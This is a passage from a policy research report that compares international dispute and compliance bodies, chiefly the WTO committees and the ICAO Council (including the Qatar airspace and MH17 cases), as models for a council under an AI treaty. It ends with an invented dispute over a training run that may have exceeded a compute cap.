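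WTO members committed to restoring a full dispute system by 2024 but missed that date, according to Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

The committees do not seem to depend entirely on the threat of a lawsuit. Santana and Dobhal (2024), in *Canary in a coal mine*, studied 29 years of trade concerns in the Goods Council and related bodies and found that members were using these discussions more, even during the Appellate Body's paralysis. In the TBT Committee, 25 of Lachmann's 47 digital concerns date from 2020 or later. Members of the SPS Committee reported 41 concerns as resolved in 2024 alone, though some may have been settled much earlier.

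But members may be complaining more because they have fewer other options, or because there are more trade barriers to complain about. A better test would compare how often accused governments changed their rules before and after 2019. The TBT Committee has recorded too few outcomes for a reliable comparison.

The threat of a lawsuit has also survived, though in a weaker form. Members still bring cases to panels (IISD, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*), and some have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). The EU and China are both part of that agreement, so China could have pursued a case against the AI Act to a final ruling. Its chances were uncertain, partly because the TBT Agreement covers goods and lawyers disagree about whether AI is one. Still, the possibility of a lawsuit got China little of what it asked for.

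Governments will probably answer a committee's routine questions and correct minor problems even if no court can rule on the dispute later. But when they are strongly committed to a rule, they may not agree to change it during committee discussions, even if there is a working court.

WTO members also answer concerns because they need answers to their own, an incentive that an AI treaty might lack. By mid-2025, China had raised 21 of the digital concerns and been the target of 19, while the EU had raised 18 and been the target of 16. Each needs answers from the other, so neither gains much by refusing to talk. Most parties to an AI treaty would have no frontier developers, so they would ask questions but seldom have to answer any. The United States and China would therefore have less reason to reply carefully.

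## The International Civil Aviation Organization: a council that could judge but preferred to broker

The 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, elect 36 of their number to its Council. The Council can help governments settle a dispute or decide the case itself, whereas the WTO separates discussing a complaint from ruling on it. India brought the first case in 1952, but the Council did not rule on who was right in any dispute until 2025, when it found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

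This record helps to show whether governments settle more readily when the council that is brokering could also rule against them.

### How Article 84 works

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created ICAO and sets the basic rules for international flights. If states disagree about the meaning or application of the convention or its annexes and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, Article 84 lets any state concerned ask the Council to decide. The accused state cannot block the case by refusing consent, as it could under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Council members may not vote on a dispute to which they are parties.

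The losing side has 60 days to appeal, either to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). ICAO's appeal stage still works, unlike the WTO's. The loser has an obvious reason to appeal, because Article 86 suspends most Council decisions until the appeal is over. The one exception is a decision on whether an airline is obeying the convention, which normally stays in effect during the appeal. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the articles that set these rules.

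The Assembly, where all the members sit, must penalize a state in default by suspending its voting rights, and every member must close its airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. But governments have never used the airline ban because it is too sensitive, according to Alshamsi and Sipos in *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council*.

The states on the Council appoint diplomats, who elect a President who has no vote, as Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* explains. Having no vote puts the President in a better position to mediate in a case. The Council can also ask an outside person or body to carry out an inquiry or give an expert opinion at any stage of a case.

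### Seventy years of settlements

Alshamsi and Sipos list ten cases between 1952 and 2022. In the first, Pakistan had closed a large area near the Afghan border to Indian aircraft. India considered the closure unreasonable and pointed out that Iranian airlines still flew scheduled services through the same airspace.

Alshamsi and Sipos write that the Council settled the matter within months and obliged both governments to let each other's aircraft through. More likely, the two governments negotiated the terms with the Council's encouragement. A formal judgment is very unlikely, since ICAO describes its 2025 decision as the first on the merits of any dispute. In January 1953 the Council officially noted that the governments had settled.

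The dispute was fairly easy to broker. Anyone could check whether Iranian aircraft were crossing the area, so there was little room to disagree about the facts, and Pakistan could open a route without admitting that it had broken the convention.

In 1971 the roles were reversed, and Pakistan brought a complaint against India to the Council. Two Kashmiri militants had hijacked an Indian airliner and taken it to Pakistan, and India had responded by banning Pakistani flights over its territory. India argued that the Council had no power to hear the case. The Council disagreed, India appealed, and the ICJ (1972) upheld the Council's jurisdiction. By then the two countries had fought another war. They later suspended the Council proceedings and settled the matter themselves.

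Cuba's case against the United States, which ended in 1998, is an example of the President's work. Relations between the two countries were terrible. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets had shot down two unarmed American light aircraft that were looking for Cuban emigrants at sea, killing four people. At the UN Security Council's request, ICAO investigated and concluded that the light aircraft had been over the high seas, not in Cuban airspace.

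Cuba's own complaint was about the right of Cuban airliners to fly over the United States. According to Alshamsi and Sipos, politics discouraged the Council from dealing with it directly. The Council turned to the two governments, its President mediated, and they agreed to discontinue the case. ICAO thus established the facts about the shooting and brokered a deal about the overflights without judging either government.

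The United States brought its own case in 2000, over European limits on older, noisier aircraft. It also ended without a ruling, after ICAO's members agreed on a common approach to aircraft noise and the EU replaced its rule. As this case shows, a council that makes rules can sometimes settle a dispute by improving them.

Some questions never became cases. In 2019, India complained to ICAO that Pakistan had closed its airspace to the Indian prime minister's plane. ICAO replied that flights carrying national leaders are "state aircraft", which the convention does not cover (The Diplomat, *The Legal Battle for Air Superiority*, 2019). The answer did not help India, but it came quickly and required no vote.

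The Council's reluctance to rule is understandable. A diplomat who votes against a government may soon need its support on safety standards, and most members gain nothing from taking sides in other countries' disputes.

### The airspace around Qatar

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut off all land, sea and air traffic with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorist groups. Qatari airliners had to detour through Iranian and Turkish airspace. The longer journeys used more fuel, and some routes now required larger aircraft.

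The most practical help came from outside Article 84. The Council can consider any matter relating to the convention that a member refers to it, and that July it met at Qatar's request to discuss the closures. ICAO officials worked with the governments on contingency routes over the international waters of the Gulf. The routes eased the congestion but did not reopen the four states' airspace. They were probably possible so soon because nobody had to decide whether the closures were legal.

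In October Qatar began formal proceedings under Article 84 and a parallel case under a separate agreement on transit flights. The four states replied that the real dispute was about much more than aviation, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate before filing. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). The states appealed five days later.

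After two years, the ICJ held in *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020) that the Council could hear a disagreement about the Chicago Convention even if the disagreement had arisen in a broader political context. An AI treaty's council would need the same principle, because a government accused of an illegal training run could nearly always say that the accusation was part of a wider rivalry.

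The Court also confirmed that a state must make a genuine attempt to negotiate before it files a case. But the talks need not be bilateral, and the state may stop once they are futile or deadlocked. Qatar's efforts inside ICAO counted, just as collective negotiation had in the *South West Africa* cases.

The four states had also complained about the Council's procedure, including its failure to give reasons for its decision. The Court answered that their objections raised objective questions of law and that the procedure had not been fundamentally unfair. Because the Court could correct a legal mistake on appeal, the Council's failure to give reasons did less harm than it would have in a court of last resort.

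The Council never ruled on the closures. The five governments reached an agreement at a Gulf summit in Saudi Arabia on 5 January 2021, less than six months after the judgments. The Court probably deserves little credit for this, because the agreement ended a much larger quarrel, and Alshamsi and Sipos think the parties reached it regardless of the Council proceedings. The airspace dispute had lasted three years and seven months, and the appeal over jurisdiction took up more than half of that time.

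### MH17

On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile brought down Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, including 196 Dutch nationals and 38 residents of Australia. In May 2018, a joint team of investigators from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine announced that the launcher had come from a Russian army unit. Russia denied any involvement.

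Australia and the Netherlands went to the Council in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council decided a year later that it had jurisdiction, as Wong and Dreyfus (2023) announced in *ICAO Council decision jurisdiction MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia walked out in June 2024, saying that it did not recognise that jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

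The Council carried on without Russia, which the two-member arms control commissions could not have done. On 12 May 2025, after written submissions and hearings over several sessions, it voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law".

Even then the Council returned to negotiation rather than setting a sum for reparations. Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* reported that Australia and the Netherlands had asked the Council to order talks with Russia and to facilitate them. On 30 June the Council issued its reasoned decision and ordered both sides to begin good-faith negotiations on reparations immediately, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*.

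That August, Australia and the Netherlands sent Russia two diplomatic notes asking for talks. Russia never answered them, according to a European Union statement (2026), and appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025.

Russia mainly argues that the convention does not apply to armed conflict at all, which would leave the Council without jurisdiction. It relies on Article 89, under which the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states involved in case of war. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the finding that the conduct was Russia's, and the scope of the Council's powers.

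The Council had read Article 89 more narrowly. In its view, a state does not violate Article 3 bis if it uses force in accordance with the UN Charter, or if its operations in an armed conflict respect the laws of war. Pezzano (2026) goes further in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, arguing that a state should not be able to escape its obligations through a war it started illegally. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

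An AI treaty with a national security exception could stall in the same way, with the parties spending years arguing over whether the exception applies before anyone examines the disputed training run.

By November 2026 the appeal had reached the merits stage. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia had nine grounds of appeal and that the Council's decision was "frozen" (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). Article 86 does suspend the decision automatically, so more than twelve years after the crash, Russia is under no enforceable order from the Council to negotiate.

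States could apply political pressure without waiting for the Court. That same month, Russia decided not to stand for election to the Council after Ukraine, the United States and European countries jointly opposed it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Украина и партнеры дожали* (УНН, 2026).

### Whether diplomats can judge

Zakharova also called the Council politically biased and controlled by the West. People with no stake in MH17 have made a milder version of this complaint for decades. Michael Milde, a former legal director of ICAO, argued that truly legal disputes "can be settled only by a true judicial body". The Council's members are diplomats who act on instructions from their governments, and few of them are lawyers. Alshamsi and Sipos add that 36 governments decide on behalf of 193, so a state without a seat has to seek support from those that have one. They recommend a separate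 judicial body.

The MH17 decision is some evidence against the critics. On 9 July 2025, nine days after the Council issued its reasons, the professional judges of the European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion as the Council's diplomats, unanimously finding Russia responsible for the downing. This does not show how well the Council would judge a case in which the evidence was weak or the accused had more allies.

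Russia's more specific complaint is that the Council refused to commission a full international investigation and accepted the joint team's results on trust. Both claimants belonged to that team, and the Council's rules would have allowed it to order its own inquiry. But Russia is poorly placed to make this complaint, since the European Court of Human Rights also found that it had obstructed the investigation. A council could avoid relying on an investigation involving the claimants if it divided the work as the OPCW does, with inspectors establishing the facts before governments vote.

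Judges have disagreed about the Council's role in deciding cases. The ICJ acknowledged in 2020 that "judicial propriety" is difficult to apply to the Council, but saw no threat to the Council's role in settling disputes. In an opinion published with one of the judgments (ICJ 2020), a judge argued that the Council is not a judicial organ at all, and that its proper task is to give authoritative rulings based on its specialist knowledge of aviation. That role would also suit an AI council better than judging. Governments might accept its answer on whether fine-tuning counts towards a compute cap, even if they would never let it try them for a breach.

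### What the power to judge adds

Defenders of Article 84 can point out that the parties settled at least five of the ten cases after a formal complaint: both cases between India and Pakistan, Cuba's, the one about aircraft noise, and Qatar's. An accused government might well prefer a deal it helped write over a ruling it cannot control.

For seventy years the Council never ruled on the merits of a dispute, so governments had little reason to expect that it would, and an appeal would suspend any decision it did make. The settlements of the early 1950s and 1998 seem to owe at least as much to the subject matter as to the prospect of a ruling. A right to fly over another country's territory is easy to trade because governments can grant it in stages, limit it to certain routes or exchange it for the same right.

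Article 84 clearly lets the accuser open a case and keep it open. Pakistan's complaint survived India's objection, and Qatar's survived the objections of four neighbours. An accused government may still refuse to settle, but the council can hear the case without its permission.

The same power has a drawback, because accused governments can contest it. India, Qatar's neighbours, Russia and Iran all began by disputing the Council's right to hear the case. Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 over Tehran in January 2020. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took it to the Council, and Iran appealed against the Council's decision of March 2025, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) reported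 that the four governments filed their written reply in March 2026. More than six years after the crash, the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction. A council that could only ask questions and suggest terms would give an accused government less to contest.

Ruling on a dispute can also make it harder for a council to broker a settlement. Australia and the Netherlands wanted the Council to help with the talks on reparations, but Russia was unlikely to accept help from a body that had just ruled against it.

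Accused governments can also use Article 84. Russia has filed a case against 37 states over the airspace bans and aviation sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* suggests that Russia probably wants concessions on the sanctions, and warns that the Council may be unable to reach a decision. A decision needs the votes of a majority of all Council members, but parties to the case cannot vote. When dozens of states are on one side, too few members may be left to form that majority. If the same rule had applied when 45 governments jointly questioned Russia about Navalny, they would have done better to let one or two of them bring the complaint.

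For an AI treaty, the contingency routes around Qatar look like a better model than the litigation. If two governments disagreed about whether a training run was legal, the council could propose temporary monitoring at the data centre while they argued. Its president could handle the talks and have no vote on any later finding. If negotiators give the council power to order a temporary pause in training, they should copy the exception for airlines in Article 86 so that the order stays in effect during an appeal.

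## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six older bodies.

| Body | Who can start a procedure | Whether the accused can block it | Its own facts | Rewards or costs behind it | How public it is | How its main disputes ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission | Either government | It could not stop a question, but nothing passed without its agreement | None; each side used its own satellites | The prospect of further arms agreements | Private, unless both sides agreed to publish | Silos explained; disputed radar use and silo shelters stopped; Krasnoyarsk radar given up after talks between ministers |
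| Biological Weapons Convention meetings | Any party | It cannot block a meeting, but it can block an agreed conclusion | None | A complaint to the Security Council | Private debate; governments may publish their papers | No conclusion in 1997 or 2022 |
| OPCW | Any party | No | Inspectors and laboratories | Suspension of rights; limits on chemical trade | Consultations mostly private; votes and main findings public | Syria lost its vote and cooperated only after Assad fell; Russia denied the poisonings |
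| Montreal Protocol committee | Another party, the secretariat or the government itself | No, and it cannot help write the recommendations | Mostly governments' own data | Aid and trade rights | Published decisions | Russia stopped making CFCs five years late; China acted on CFC-11 outside the procedure |
| WTO committees | Any member | No | None; they rely on members' notices and answers | The threat of a lawsuit, weaker since 2019 | Exchanges go into the minutes | Some draft rules dropped or delayed; laws that mattered to governments kept |
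| ICAO Council | Any state concerned | No, but it can contest jurisdiction and appeal | It may order an inquiry | Loss of votes; a ban on airlines | Announced rulings | At least five of ten cases settled; MH17 ruling under appeal |

In all six cases, a government could raise a complaint without the accused government's consent. The Council of Europe's AI convention is weaker on this point, because its Conference can help with a dispute only if both sides consent. Accused governments in the six cases could still give poor answers, and what happened next depended mostly on the evidence and on what each side stood to gain.

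A council does not always need its own inspectors. Neither the Standing Consultative Commission nor the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings had any, but the commission did far better in the 1970s. American intelligence could watch a Soviet silo for years and compare its use with the official explanation, whereas nobody at the convention's 1997 meeting could check where the insects in Cuba had come from. Inspectors matter most when members have no good evidence of their own, as is usually the case for all but a few governments.

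Governments rarely used the penalties available to them. The OPCW suspended one member's rights, the Montreal Protocol's parties never carried out their threat to stop Russia's CFC trade, and no government has enforced ICAO's airline ban. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, list both incentives and penalties as ways to support a treaty. In the older cases, incentives did more than penalties to bring governments into compliance. Russia closed its CFC factories with foreign aid, and the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted a new arms agreement.

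The cases show no such clear pattern for publicity. The Americans and Soviets settled their early disputes in private, while China acted on CFC-11 after scientists and campaigners had published their evidence. Privacy probably helps most while a government can still change course without admitting anything.

### Doubt, incapacity and deliberate violation

A council that can only facilitate should do best when a rule is unclear or a government cannot comply, and worst when a government cheats and hides it. The older cases broadly fit this pattern.

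The commission's disputes over silos, air-defence radars and shelters all involved puzzling conduct or loosely worded rules, and all ended without a finding of violation. Governments that had fallen behind schedule in dismantling missile launchers or destroying chemical weapons were also fairly easy to deal with. The Montreal Protocol's early reporting problems were similar. Four years after governments signed the treaty, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, according to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. The parties and the secretariat worked hard to close the gap, with some success.

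The results were much worse when the violation was deliberate. Questions from other governments did not get Moscow to tell the truth about Sverdlovsk or move the Krasnoyarsk radar, and years of consultations did not produce a complete declaration from the Assad government. In all three cases the truth came out under leaders who had not made the original decision. A council can keep a question open until such a change of leadership happens.

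Several cases do not fit the pattern that disputes over unclear terms are easier to resolve than deliberate violations. The makers of CFC-11 cheated deliberately and in secret, but emissions soon fell. The culprits were private firms, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once other countries knew about the cheating. The dispute over the SS-19 missile was about an undefined word, which should have made it easy to settle, but the Soviets had apparently wanted the word left undefined.

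China's Cybersecurity Law and the EU's AI Act fit even less well. China and the EU hid nothing and could have changed their laws, but each cared more about keeping its law than satisfying its critics. At the 2022 meeting on Ukraine's laboratories, Russia, the accuser, was the obstacle because it would not accept any answer the accused were likely to give.

How much a government must give up to comply therefore seems to predict the outcome better than the type of breach does. That would explain why Moscow gave way on its air-defence radars so much sooner than on the Krasnoyarsk radar. Part of this pattern is hindsight, since outsiders tend to judge how much a government had to give up by how hard it resisted. Concealment is a separate problem, because the two sides have nothing definite to bargain over until someone establishes the facts.

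### How a body without force can change conduct

The most obvious way for a council without binding authority to help is to supply information, but that information often influences governments other than the accused, as the OPCW's findings on Syria did. Good information can also clear an innocent government, as it did in the case of the Soviet silos.

A council can help parties agree on what a rule means before anyone has built something expensive. Chayes and Chayes describe what looks like a missed chance to do so. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviets had placed other early-warning radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, although the ABM Treaty required such radars to stand on the country's periphery. The United States did not react, which some observers thought encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres inland. If the Americans had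 used the treaty's commission to agree on how far inland the "periphery" extended, the Soviets would have had less room to test the limit.

Clear law seems to help with disputes more generally. Huth, Croco and Appel studied territorial disputes between 1945 and 2000 and argue that unambiguous legal principles affect whether states negotiate and whether they reach a final settlement. But precise wording can also create loopholes, because a detailed list of prohibitions implies that everything else is allowed.

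Staying silent or standing alone can harm a state even when the law permits it. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade. Any party could legally opt out. Japan, a major importer, chose not to, and the head of its environment agency said the aim was "to avoid isolation in the international community". Chayes and Chayes add that people at the meeting openly suggested that the parties would refuse Japan's offer to host the next meeting if it opted out.

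This pressure works only on a government that cares what other governments think. Russia does not seem to have minded that its answers about Navalny did not satisfy the governments that asked. Losing support may have mattered more to it in 2026, when it decided not to stand for ICAO's Council.

A council can also make it easier for a state to back down. With no formal verdict against them, the Soviets could stop the disputed radar use and the Americans could give up their silo shelters without losing face.

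A verdict can sometimes help a government back down, though, by giving its leaders someone to blame. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) tests this "political cover" explanation of why governments take territorial disputes to court, and also considers a realist explanation based on power. According to the political-cover explanation, a leader who could not politically survive giving away land in negotiations can tell voters that a tribunal required it. A council's recommendation offers less cover, because the opposition can point out that the government was free to refuse.

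### When nobody believes the broker

A broker often has to tell one side that the other will not back down. In a compliance dispute, for example, the council's president might warn the accused government that its accuser will leave the treaty unless it receives concessions. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) uses a mathematical model to explain why such a warning may not be credible from a neutral broker.

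In the model, two sides bargain over something worth 1. The first side is content with the current division, which gives it 0.6. In a fight it would win 0.4 on average, at a cost of 0.3. The second side might fight for a larger share, but the first side does not know what a fight would cost the second, only that any cost between 0 and 0.4 is equally likely. If the cost is below 0.2, the second side would rather fight than accept the current division.

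The first side makes one offer, and the second side either accepts it or fights. Before the offer, a mediator receives a clue about how willing the second side is to fight. The clue is right 60 per cent of the time, and the mediator can report it honestly or lie.

These numbers come from Kydd's illustrations, and the results below follow from his formulas. Suppose the clue suggests that the second side is unwilling to fight. If the mediator says so and the first side believes it, the first side offers an even split, and the risk of a fight is 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and warns that the second side is determined, the first side keeps a share of only about 0.42, and the risk falls to about 3 per cent.

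A mediator who only wants to prevent a fight will therefore give the warning whatever the clue suggests. The first side can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true. That side can believe a mediator who shares its interests, because that mediator would not want it to concede more than necessary.

The mediator is credible only if its bias towards the first side falls within a certain range. If a fight would also reduce the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the mediator has to care about the first side's share at least 0.8 times as much as that side does. Above about 1.4 times, the mediator is no longer credible because it would rather risk a fight than let that side concede.

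Kydd applies this to two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd cites another scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Milošević or that the threat of invasion mattered.

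Judging by Kydd's model, a council should have an accused government's friends deliver the warnings. American supporters of arms control criticized the Krasnoyarsk radar, which provides some support for this. But a government's friends often know little about how determined its accuser is, which Kydd gives as a reason why good mediators are rare.

The model covers only one part of a mediator's work. Mediators also draft proposals and offer money, as the World Bank did in the dispute over the Indus rivers. The accused government can test an inspector's soil sample, unlike a warning about someone's intentions.

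A mediator also has more reason to be honest if it expects to deal with the same governments again. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that mediators with no commitment to honesty can build trust in a single encounter only if they care about the issue, hold moderate views on it and do not stand to lose too much from conflict. A standing council deals with its members repeatedly, so if they caught its president exaggerating, the president would find the next dispute much harder to mediate.

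Mediators may have other ways to be credible. According to PoliSciData's *Why Democracies and IO Ties Make Mediators More Credible*, which summarises work by Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues, democratic governments face consequences at home for deceiving people during mediation. *Biased Mediation* uses another model to show that biased mediators can be as effective as neutral ones, and that disputants will accept them if the bias is not too strong. This work suggests that neutrality alone does not make a mediator credible, but it does not show that every good mediator must take sides.

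### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Researchers disagree about how much a treaty needs penalties. In the managerial view, which Chayes and Chayes defend, governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or skills, or large changes take time. The remedy is therefore mostly discussion, technical help and better information.

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect governments to comply. Officials follow existing rules by habit, since weighing the pros and cons again each time would take too much work. Governments also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, but treat it as a useful working assumption.

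Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance. Drivers on American highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. The United States likewise kept to the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though Chayes and Chayes regard the radar as a clear violation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but offer a different explanation, that governments may comply because they sign undemanding treaties. They illustrate this with an imagined school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district still make few mistakes after having their rehearsals cut by three-quarters, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the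 orchestras are now playing easier music.

Downs and colleagues call the missing factor the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. Both gain from the deal, but each could gain more in the short run by cheating. To deter this, the other country must be ready to suspend the deal for long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. In their example, a 5 per cent reduction needs a suspension of two periods, and even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot support a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

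Evidence from Downs and colleagues suggests that two of the six bodies supervised treaties that demanded little. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which the Standing Consultative Commission helped to oversee, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and put few limits on better missiles. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mainly formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. Success at supervising treaties like these is weaker evidence that a council without penalties could supervise a demanding one.

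The managerial view also doesn't easily explain breaches of the naval treaty that the great powers signed in the 1920s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the treaty's limit by about 3,000 tons. Both navies could presumably have built smaller ships, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the reason. More recently, some European governments missed targets under the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution. The wording was clear, the governments had had enough time, and those with greater political capacity did no better.

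The best managerial reply is that governments have to impose the penalties and usually don't want to, because sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Most of the penalties in the six bodies' record went unused, which fits this argument. A treaty that is easy for most members to comply with can also be very hard for one, as the Montreal Protocol was for Russia, which eventually closed its CFC factories anyway.

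Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They add that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes than about how to impose penalties.

The case of oil tankers can support both views. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check, which fits the managerial view, but breaking it also carried a penalty that shipowners could not ignore.

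Koremenos (2014) finds that agreements without formal inducements to comply are not necessarily meaningless, because governments may enforce them in other ways. The United States did so during the Krasnoyarsk dispute by refusing to conclude a new arms treaty.

The managerial view therefore fits most of the six bodies' routine work, and the enforcement view fits the disputes in which compliance required a large sacrifice. A tight cap on AI training would be a deep commitment in this sense for countries with leading developers.

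### Binding and non-binding settlement in the statistics

Studies of many disputes generally support binding settlement. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, found that states were more likely to keep agreements with each other on contentious issues when an international institution, rather than another kind of third party, had taken an active part, particularly when the institution had used a binding procedure.

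States nevertheless seldom choose binding procedures (Gent and Shannon, *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, 2011). In one database of 270 disputes over maritime areas, governments made 935 peaceful attempts at a settlement but used arbitration or a court in only 29 of the disputes, or about 11 per cent.

Non-binding help also has statistical support. Kydd cites William Dixon's study of 640 disputes between states after the Second World War, which links mediation and communication with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. He also cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator. These studies are little help in judging whether mediation works better than a court, because they did not compare the two on the same disputes. Civil wars are also very different from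 arguments about treaty compliance.

Even studies that do compare them face the problem of selection. States decide which disputes to send to a court and which to a mediator, so the two may receive very different cases. Suppose there are 50 easy disputes and 50 hard ones, and that 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones will settle whichever route they take. If states send 20 easy disputes and five hard ones to court and the rest to mediators, 76 per cent of the court's cases will settle and 48 per cent of the mediators' will, even though the choice of route has no effect on whether a dispute settles.

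Something like this may happen with territorial claims. Gent and Shannon (2014) modelled arbitration and court cases as part of bargaining between states that could go to war. They expected states to seek and obey rulings only when the likely result matched the balance of power between them. In territorial disputes, they found that states were less likely to comply when the ruling required greater concessions from the stronger side. If states avoid court when they expect such a ruling, the cases that reach a judgment will tend to be ones where both sides can accept the result.

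Selection can also send the harder disputes to court. If leaders go to court for political cover, courts will receive some disputes that are too sensitive for negotiators to settle. Lawsuits are expensive, so governments may settle small disputes first and sue only over the serious ones, as they probably do at the WTO. The direction of the bias probably varies between treaties, and correcting for it requires knowing how hard each dispute was at the start.

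*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) finds problems of this kind in nearly all research on compliance. What counts as success can also be unclear. In a thesis on territorial conflicts, Prawer tests the idea that most arbitrations and court cases manage a conflict rather than resolve it, and notes that researchers know little about why binding procedures resolve conflicts at such high rates.

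The evidence on the six older bodies also has a selection problem. Disputes that officials settle with a phone call leave little public record, while the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and MH17 are extensively documented. The known cases therefore probably make facilitation look worse than it is. But governments also like to take credit for quiet diplomacy, and outsiders can't verify those claims.

A fairer comparison would follow similar disputes in the same body before and after its powers changed, as the WTO's did in 2019. ICAO's first ruling on the merits may allow another such comparison, since governments now have more reason to believe its Council will decide a case if they do not settle it.

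## An accusation over an AI training run, taken through the council step by step

The dispute in this section is invented. A treaty caps any AI training run at 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and State A accuses State B of exceeding it. Both states agree that B ran 1,000 chips for 30 days and that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100.

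If the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real clusters achieve well under that maximum, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. The share they achieve is called utilisation. B's run would have used about 7.8 × 10²³ operations at 30 per cent utilisation and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ at 50 per cent. It would have exceeded the legal cap at any utilisation above about 39 per cent, so A cannot tell from the chips and dates alone whether B complied.

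Sensors would not easily settle the matter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chip utilisation can range from below 1 to around 90 per cent, and that even physical measurements offer no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation.

A would probably not have found the cluster by satellite either. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a thousand such chips draw about 1 megawatt and need the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. Satellite detection becomes reliable only at about ten times that size. So suppose that the treaty requires governments to register their chips and report when the chips run, and that A took its figures from B's entry in the register. An intelligence source has also told A that the cluster ran at 50 per cent, and A does not want to expose the source.

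The treaty's council cannot rule on the case. B is supposed to answer questions within five days, but nothing happens if it doesn't, and nobody may enter its data centre without its consent.

### Asking for numbers

To convene the two sides, the council asks A for a written complaint that gives the site, the dates and the number of chips. Those facts are enough to show that B could have exceeded the cap, so A can leave out its source. B can decline to attend, or send a diplomat who knows nothing about the cluster. The council should ask both governments to bring engineers and should hold the first session in private.

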